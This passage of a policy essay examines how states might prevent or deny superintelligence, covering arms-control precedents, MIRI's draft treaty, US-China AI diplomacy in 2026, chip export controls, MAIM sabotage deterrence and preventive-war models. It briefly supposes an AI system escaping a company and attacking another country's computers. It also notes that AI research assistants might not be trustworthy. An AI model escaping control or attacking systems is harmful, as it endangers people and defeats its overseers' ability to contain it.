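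Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing bombs within three months. They would work out the controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. The United States then had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

Each government asked the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors across the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs, and their survey would have been useful to anyone choosing targets. Gromyko's plan would have made the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one, and the Soviet Union was already doing so. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure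 that others could not arm.

In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The talks continued without result, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 and seems to have wanted his own bomb more than a world without any.

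### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but they promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they got access to nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons either.

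Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly track nuclear material. They aim to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing. This gives other governments a chance to react before a state has a weapon.

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own bombs, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting the sites it had declared, so the agency later sought wider powers to inspect undeclared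 sites.

The treaty, along with American alliances and pressure, probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low. It survived four exceptions because a new nuclear state did not end the world or make the other members' restraint pointless. A treaty against uncontrolled superintelligence might fail after a single exception, because one such system could do either.

### Two bans without inspectors

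The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a permanent seat and could veto any action.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed germ weapons under cover of civilian research and eventually employed about 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but only learned how large the programme was after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

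Germ weapons are hard to inspect for because a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and a state can destroy its stocks and grow new ones quickly. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets and the country's defences against germ weapons, which is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

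The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has fared better. It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. Several armies had worked on such lasers and a Chinese company was already advertising one, but no army had used them widely. The Red Cross campaigned against them, and the Pentagon cancelled one of its own that autumn. Armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors.

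People who want to prohibit superintelligence cite the ban on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before the weapons spread. But the ban does not cover development, and few governments thought that blinding lasers would decide a war.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed within weeks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement is a few lines long and does not explain how governments would recognise a project to build superintelligence or what they would do if they found one.

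The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, tried to fill in these details a month later. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

| Articles | What they require |
|---|---|
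| I | No party develops superintelligence or allows anyone under its jurisdiction to do so |
| III | A council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus, and a technical body runs the system |
| IV | No training runs above 10²⁴ calculations; inspectors approve and monitor those above 10²² |
| V | Owners keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility |
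| VIII and IX | Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence and check on the researchers |
| X to XII | Inspections of suspected violations, a process for settling disputes, and "protective actions" against violators |

The limits on training are strict. Two models from 2025 that anyone can download exceeded the maximum amount of computation, DeepSeek-R1 by using about four times as much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site for any training run between the two thresholds and approve it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

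The limit on clusters is meant to make secret training too slow. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their rated speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. They would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days.

The institute cites precedents for most of these measures. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign an agreement, so the institute uses as a model an existing arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwanese nuclear plants. The institute says these precedents show that such measures are politically possible, not that they would work for AI.

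Some of the precedents also show the problems with such limits. The 1974 cap did not formally take effect until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. The 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies started competing in cruisers. A treaty that capped only computing power would similarly push developers to improve their algorithms.

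The draft also resembles the Baruch Plan, with chips in place of uranium. Governments would have to reveal where their chips are before they could be sure the other side had stopped. An important difference is that the draft gives China a veto, whereas the Baruch Plan would have removed the Soviet Union's veto over punishments for violations.

### What inspectors could see

| | What outsiders can count | What is hard to see | Civilian uses |
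|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Silos, submarines and bombers | Missiles in storage | Few |
| Germ weapons | Very little | What a laboratory is for | Medicine and vaccines |
| AI | Chips, data centres and electricity use | What the chips are computing, new algorithms, copied models | Most of the economy |

AI is easier to inspect than germ weapons because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. Governments could track new chips from the factory and use sales records, power data, informants and spies to find existing ones. The institute wants them to find the existing chips because even a small share of the world's total, if hidden, could be enough for a dangerous training run.

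Missiles are easier to inspect than AI. Satellites can count missile silos. A trained model, unlike a missile, is a file that can be copied, and even one with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. A data centre that serves ordinary customers by day could also train a model at night.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why a technology's civilian uses make it harder for states to agree to limit it. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely. If it is also spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, close inspection reveals many unrelated secrets. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, as they do for AI.

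The draft treaty would partly limit what inspections reveal. The training runs that inspectors examined would be small and use approved methods, so inspecting them would reveal less than inspecting today's leading projects. Inspectors would work on site under supervision and could not take data away. But they would also have to check large clusters running existing models, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, and a government might reasonably refuse. The institute hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually report what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing anything else, but it says these methods are at an early stage.

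### How better algorithms erode a limit

The institute assumes that the number of calculations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations would, in a little over four years, be as good as a run of 10²⁶ is today, which is more than Anthropic used for most of the models it released in 2026. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, reaching that point would take about two years.

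To stay equally strict, the treaty would have to cut its limits to a third every year. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the institute considers wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress.

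This is why the draft also bans some research. The institute estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they inspect. States have restricted research before, for example in nuclear physics, but building a nuclear weapon also requires rare materials, whereas anyone with chips can use a better algorithm.

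Recent progress has weakened this part of the plan. The draft's controls focus on training. The institute warns that governments would also have to control the use of existing models if those models could do much of the work of AI research. AI does a growing share of that work. A small team could ask an existing model to look for better algorithms, and interviewing researchers would not reveal what the model had found.

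### Where diplomacy stands

AI was a major topic at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

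Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to license AI developers and halt work on AI that improves itself. No declaration can limit the United States and China, which build the most capable models, without their consent.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This is the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text the White House published, which is nearly the same but uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology. Neither government's text defines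 an incident or limits what either country may build.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could help if an AI system escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the second government might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate one.

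Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which is much broader.

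China's written account does not mention an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. A human who approves a long list of targets without examining any of them could count as "involved".

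The United States and China made an earlier and firmer commitment on a narrower subject in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. Even this commitment has no inspectors, and it concerns how militaries use AI rather than how capable AI becomes.

The US-China rivalry alone does not rule out a stronger agreement. States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval within a country, such as a change of leader, can create an opening for agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

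### The case against a ban

The institute acknowledges that the ban in its treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. The treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep the AI they already have. But a general model that could speed up all of medicine would be illegal, and some patients would die waiting for treatments. The institute replies that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than people accept from any other technology. This is persuasive to someone who believes the 10% estimate, but someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the treaty.

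A shorter pause would have smaller drawbacks, and a few years might be enough if AI can soon do much of the research on keeping AI under control, as AI companies hope. The institute argues that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that nobody could rely on their help without knowing they were trustworthy. It accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Governments could agree to a long ban and end it early, which would be easier than extending a short one while companies were waiting to restart.

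Critics also worry about who would hold power under a ban. Two governments would decide which training runs were allowed anywhere in the world, and each would have a reason to monitor researchers and computers at home. An authoritarian government could misuse those powers, and a democratic one might not give them up. The institute argues that racing is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could dominate everyone else. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and controllable enough for someone to use. If it is decades away, the ban would create the surveillance long before that danger existed.

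Defection is another problem. The institute thinks if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They could press other states to join by controlling the supply of chips, but a government could still cheat in secret or leave.

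A country that left the treaty could quickly exceed its computing limit, because the treaty lets data centres keep running. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in a month. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more of warning, but the institute considered this too costly to be politically realistic.

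The treaty therefore depends on how fast its members would respond to a violation. The draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions but allows harsher measures, including sabotage. Governments have often been slow to act on violations, partly because they do not want to lose the agreement. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. If a coalition took five years to deal with an illegal training run, it would act far too late.

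## How states deny a technology to rivals

A government that cannot get a rival to agree to a treaty, and does not want a war, can still try to deny the rival the technology through export controls, secrecy or sabotage. It looks for an input that the rival needs and cannot easily replace, and cuts off the supply. This gains the government time while the rival finds another way.

How long denial delays a rival depends on whether a substitute exists and how much of the input still gets through by smuggling, theft or sales from a less worried ally. Rivals also react, because losing a supplier gives them good reason to build up their own industry or cut off something in return. Denial seldom lasts, so it gains a government very little unless the government uses the delay well.

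### Norwegian heavy water

German physicists in the Second World War had ruled out graphite for slowing the neutrons in a reactor, so they needed heavy water, a rare form of water. The only large producer was a plant at Vemork in Norway, which Germany captured in 1940.

In November 1942 the British sent engineers in two gliders to attack the heavy-water plant. Both gliders crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. The following February, nine Norwegian commandos got inside without firing a shot and destroyed the production equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked in November 1943, killing about 20 civilians but doing little damage to the heavy-water equipment. The Germans then decided to move their stock to Germany, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

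In early 1945 a German reactor came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but had too little heavy water and uranium. Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German research groups, later blamed the failure on the loss of heavy water from Norway. The sabotage therefore probably denied Germany a working reactor. But Germany had decided against a crash programme for a bomb in 1942, before the first raid, so the saboteurs were delaying a project much less dangerous than the Allies believed.

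### CoCom and Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17 countries, agreed on lists of restricted goods, including computers, machine tools and electronics. Any member could block another's request for an exception, but CoCom had no power to punish a country that broke the rules.

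The Soviet Union stayed well behind the West in computing. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964. The Soviet Union and its allies decided at the end of the decade to copy them, and the first copies appeared in 1972. By the 1980s, Western analysts usually put the Soviet lag in computers and chips at five to ten years. CoCom's export controls caused only part of this lag. Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce chips even from working designs, and their managers gained little by taking risks on new products.

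Some controlled goods also reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials said the equipment made Soviet submarines quieter, although quieter submarines had begun to appear before it arrived. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985 alone.

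CoCom lasted until 1994, partly because its members all feared the Soviet Union. They still argued over which exports to restrict, because each member lost sales when it refused an order and could hope that others would refuse instead.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on AI sabotage, puts the damage at 11% of the centrifuges that the worm could have affected.

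Estimates of the delay vary widely. American officials privately put it at 18 months to two years. But Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its programme. The length of the delay depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm, which nobody outside the programme knows.

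By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. American officials also blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi state oil company, where one attack wiped about 30,000 computers. Any time Stuxnet gained was still useful, because the United States and other governments were tightening sanctions and pressing Iran to negotiate. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges, a far larger cut than Stuxnet had achieved. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its programme again.

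### American controls on AI chips

Chips are the obvious AI input to deny. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield, who describes American controls as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips.

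But American policy has changed direction several times, as the table shows. Most of the table's dates come from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry for the 2025 reversal comes from Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
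| October 2022 | The United States starts requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, such as the H800 |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration decides in May not to enforce |
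| April 2025 | The administration halts sales of the weaker H20, then allows them again about three months later |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Officials begin reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad |

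The November rule addresses a large gap in the earlier ones. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s at their rated speed. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The Commerce Department's export-control office presented the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

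### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls have left China short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Memory is the tightest constraint. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

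Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly described limited access to computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so this could mean about a million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Enforcement is difficult because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the controls depend on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale but give them no way to find out.

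The effect on Chinese models is much smaller. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 chips. H800s calculated as fast as H100s but exchanged data with each other less than half as fast, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around this. DeepSeek's success shows that the first set of controls had a badly chosen limit, so it is weaker evidence against chip controls in general.

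A test from July 2026 gives some idea of how far Chinese models trail American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, try to break into a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the institutes ran with their safeguards switched off. Chinese developers are behind, but by far less than one would expect from the difference in chip production. They already own many Nvidia chips, have rented others abroad, and can learn from what American companies release. Nobody knows how good their models would be if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

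There is also some evidence that the controls spurred domestic supply. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) argues that China learned from each round of restrictions not to depend on American chips, to the point where Beijing now blocks chips Washington is willing to sell.

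But half of a market that is short of chips can still be a small number of chips. Limits on chip exports give Huawei more customers, but limits on chipmaking equipment keep its suppliers from making enough chips for them. According to Epoch AI, China's leading chip manufacturer will be stuck with older production methods until at least the end of the decade. Large sales of American chips would relieve the shortage sooner than Chinese factories could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

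CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow China down, which fits this evidence. The United States has gained some time, but it has no plan comparable to the nuclear negotiations with Iran for using that time. A larger lead would let American companies take more care, as Armstrong's model predicts, but only if they were not also racing each other.

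### Withholding models, and China's own controls

In June 2026 the United States went further and restricted the models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Those countries now have the same reason as China to want an alternative, and some of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

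On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreign users through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register such exports in advance until a final list takes effect.

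The proposal would deny the United States little, since American developers are ahead. It could matter more if China caught up, by keeping Chinese discoveries at home. China could retaliate more effectively by restricting exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025, then suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

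### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more drastic kind of denial with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and argued that no great power could accept a rival being the only one with superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. Other states would therefore sabotage a rival's project to build it, starting with covert interference and moving on to physical attacks if that failed. A government that expected this would have much less reason to start such a project.

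The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make this stand-off stable, including an unmistakable trigger and certainty about who attacked. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and might lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, which works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

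The threat of sabotage deters rivals only if states know what would trigger it, can tell when a rival has reached that point, and can stop the rival without starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the trigger a large group of AI systems doing AI research without people. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any such line would be clear, because a country could approach it in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a confrontation. Recent experience supports them. METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research, but the change had no clear starting date. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has yet shut the grid down.

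Detecting progress could be harder still. In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis notes that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge from a distance. He also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis worries that automated research might move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and point out that security at most AI companies is poor enough for foreign spies to follow their work.

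Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could work because the size and heat of today's data centres make them hard to hide or bury, and because the supply chain for chips is fragile. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects developers to recover from interference by going back to an earlier version of a model. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them.

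Partial success may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the objection that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project suffers sabotage. Let *W* be the value of getting superintelligence first, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the attempt, and *C* the extra cost of trying and failing compared with never trying. Racing is worthwhile if

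(1 − *p*)*W* > *pC*.

If *C* is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. Suppose *W* is 100. To deter the race, *C* must then be more than about 11 if sabotage works nine times out of ten, and more than 100 if it works half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that failure would be expensive, because a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would also reveal its intentions. If that weren't enough to deter it, other states would have to threaten something beyond the AI project itself, which Abecassis warns would be much more dangerous than sabotage alone.

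Escalation is the most serious problem. China could not be sure that the United States would treat an attack on a data centre as limited, and Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rehman and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say these risks come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that states could reduce them by agreeing on the steps of escalation. They are right that states might attempt sabotage anyway, but a government that openly prepares to disable its rival's data centres gives the rival a new reason to strike early or hide its work.

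Mazarr therefore recommends almost the opposite of MAIM, which works better if data centres remain vulnerable. He wants the United States to disperse and protect its own data centres, and to promise not to attack China's. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI systems resilient enough to discourage attacks. Protecting AI projects in this way would be safer if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, a well-protected project would look more threatening to everyone else.

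In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down after such sabotage. The chance of all three is about 25%, but it would be 15% if each estimate were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. His 70% depends on Chinese leaders becoming much more worried about superintelligence than their public statements suggest they are now.

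### Why better algorithms weaken denial

Export controls and sabotage mainly affect hardware, but AI also improves through better algorithms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives this as a central reason to doubt chip controls, since laboratories in China have adapted to less computing power.

Suppose the controls leave a country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumes in its draft treaty, then after about two years that tenth could do what all the chips could do today. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, this would take about one year. The same calculation applies if saboteurs destroy nine-tenths of a country's chips, though its researchers would keep their knowledge and the country could recover sooner by buying replacements.

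The leading country can also use better algorithms, and run them on more chips. Denial can therefore keep a rival behind for longer than it can keep the rival below a fixed level of capability. This helps a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous system is still dangerous if it is built two years later.

A country with few chips for experiments will probably make fewer algorithmic discoveries, although it can copy other people's. Outsiders can't easily see algorithmic progress, so a government that judged a rival by counting its chips might not know how much its chip controls had slowed that rival, or when the rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify sabotage.

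A state could also respond to a rival's lead by stealing its model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Theft might well preserve the balance of power, but it would also give a second government a dangerous system.

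## When a coming shift in power leads to war

A government that cannot hold a rival back by denial may consider attacking while it still has the advantage. Such a preventive attack is meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Two governments can go to war because one is about to become much stronger, even if they understand each other perfectly, feel no hatred and would both prefer peace.

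### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so there is nearly always a deal both sides would prefer to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of beating a weaker one. Both would be better off if the weaker state handed over 80% of the expected spoils. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states sometimes fail to make such deals. One reason is that each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

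Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*. Later, when it is stronger, it would win with probability *p* + Δ. A war would do damage worth *c*₁ to the declining state and *c*₂ to the rising state.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − *p* − *c*₁. If it waits, the rising state will not accept less than it could get by fighting later, which is *p* + Δ − *c*₂. However well the declining state bargains, it cannot keep more than the rest. Fighting now is therefore better if

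1 − *p* − *c*₁ > 1 − (*p* + Δ − *c*₂), which simplifies to Δ > *c*₁ + *c*₂.

War is attractive, in other words, when the expected shift in power is larger than both sides' costs of war put together.

For example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.4 to 0.8, a shift of 0.4, and a war would cost each side 0.15 of what is at stake, or 0.3 in total. The declining state can expect 0.45 if it fights now and at most 0.35 if it waits. Both states would do better if the rising one promised to settle for half, since it can expect only 0.25 from a war today. But the declining state attacks because it knows that the rising state, once stronger, could get 0.65 by fighting and so would have an incentive to break the promise.

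This version leaves out what the rising state can concede today. In the example, conceding something worth a little over 0.1, such as a strip of territory, would be enough to keep the peace. Bargaining fails only if the shift is too big for the rising state to compensate its rival in advance. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) therefore identifies a large and rapid change in relative power as the general condition for bargaining to fail. If a shift takes 20 years, the rising state can make a small concession each year, but if it takes a month, the state may have nothing valuable enough to hand over in time.

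Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind two other kinds of conflict. States may attack pre-emptively if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, because neither can credibly promise to give up that advantage. They may also fight over something that would make its owner stronger, as control of Czechoslovakia strengthened Germany after the Munich crisis of 1938. Conceding it doesn't secure peace, because the other side can then demand more.

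Nuclear weapons change the calculation by increasing the losses from war. Suppose a nuclear war would inflict losses on each side equal to five times what the dispute is worth, or 10 in total. A shift in the chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so no shift could justify a war certain to go nuclear. But a government might hope that a limited strike would stay limited. If a limited war causes combined losses of 0.3 and has a probability *q* of turning nuclear, the expected loss is 0.3 + 10*q*. A shift of 0.4 then justifies a strike only if *q* is below 1%. A shift of 0.9, which is closer to a decisive strategic advantage, justifies one if *q* is below 6%.

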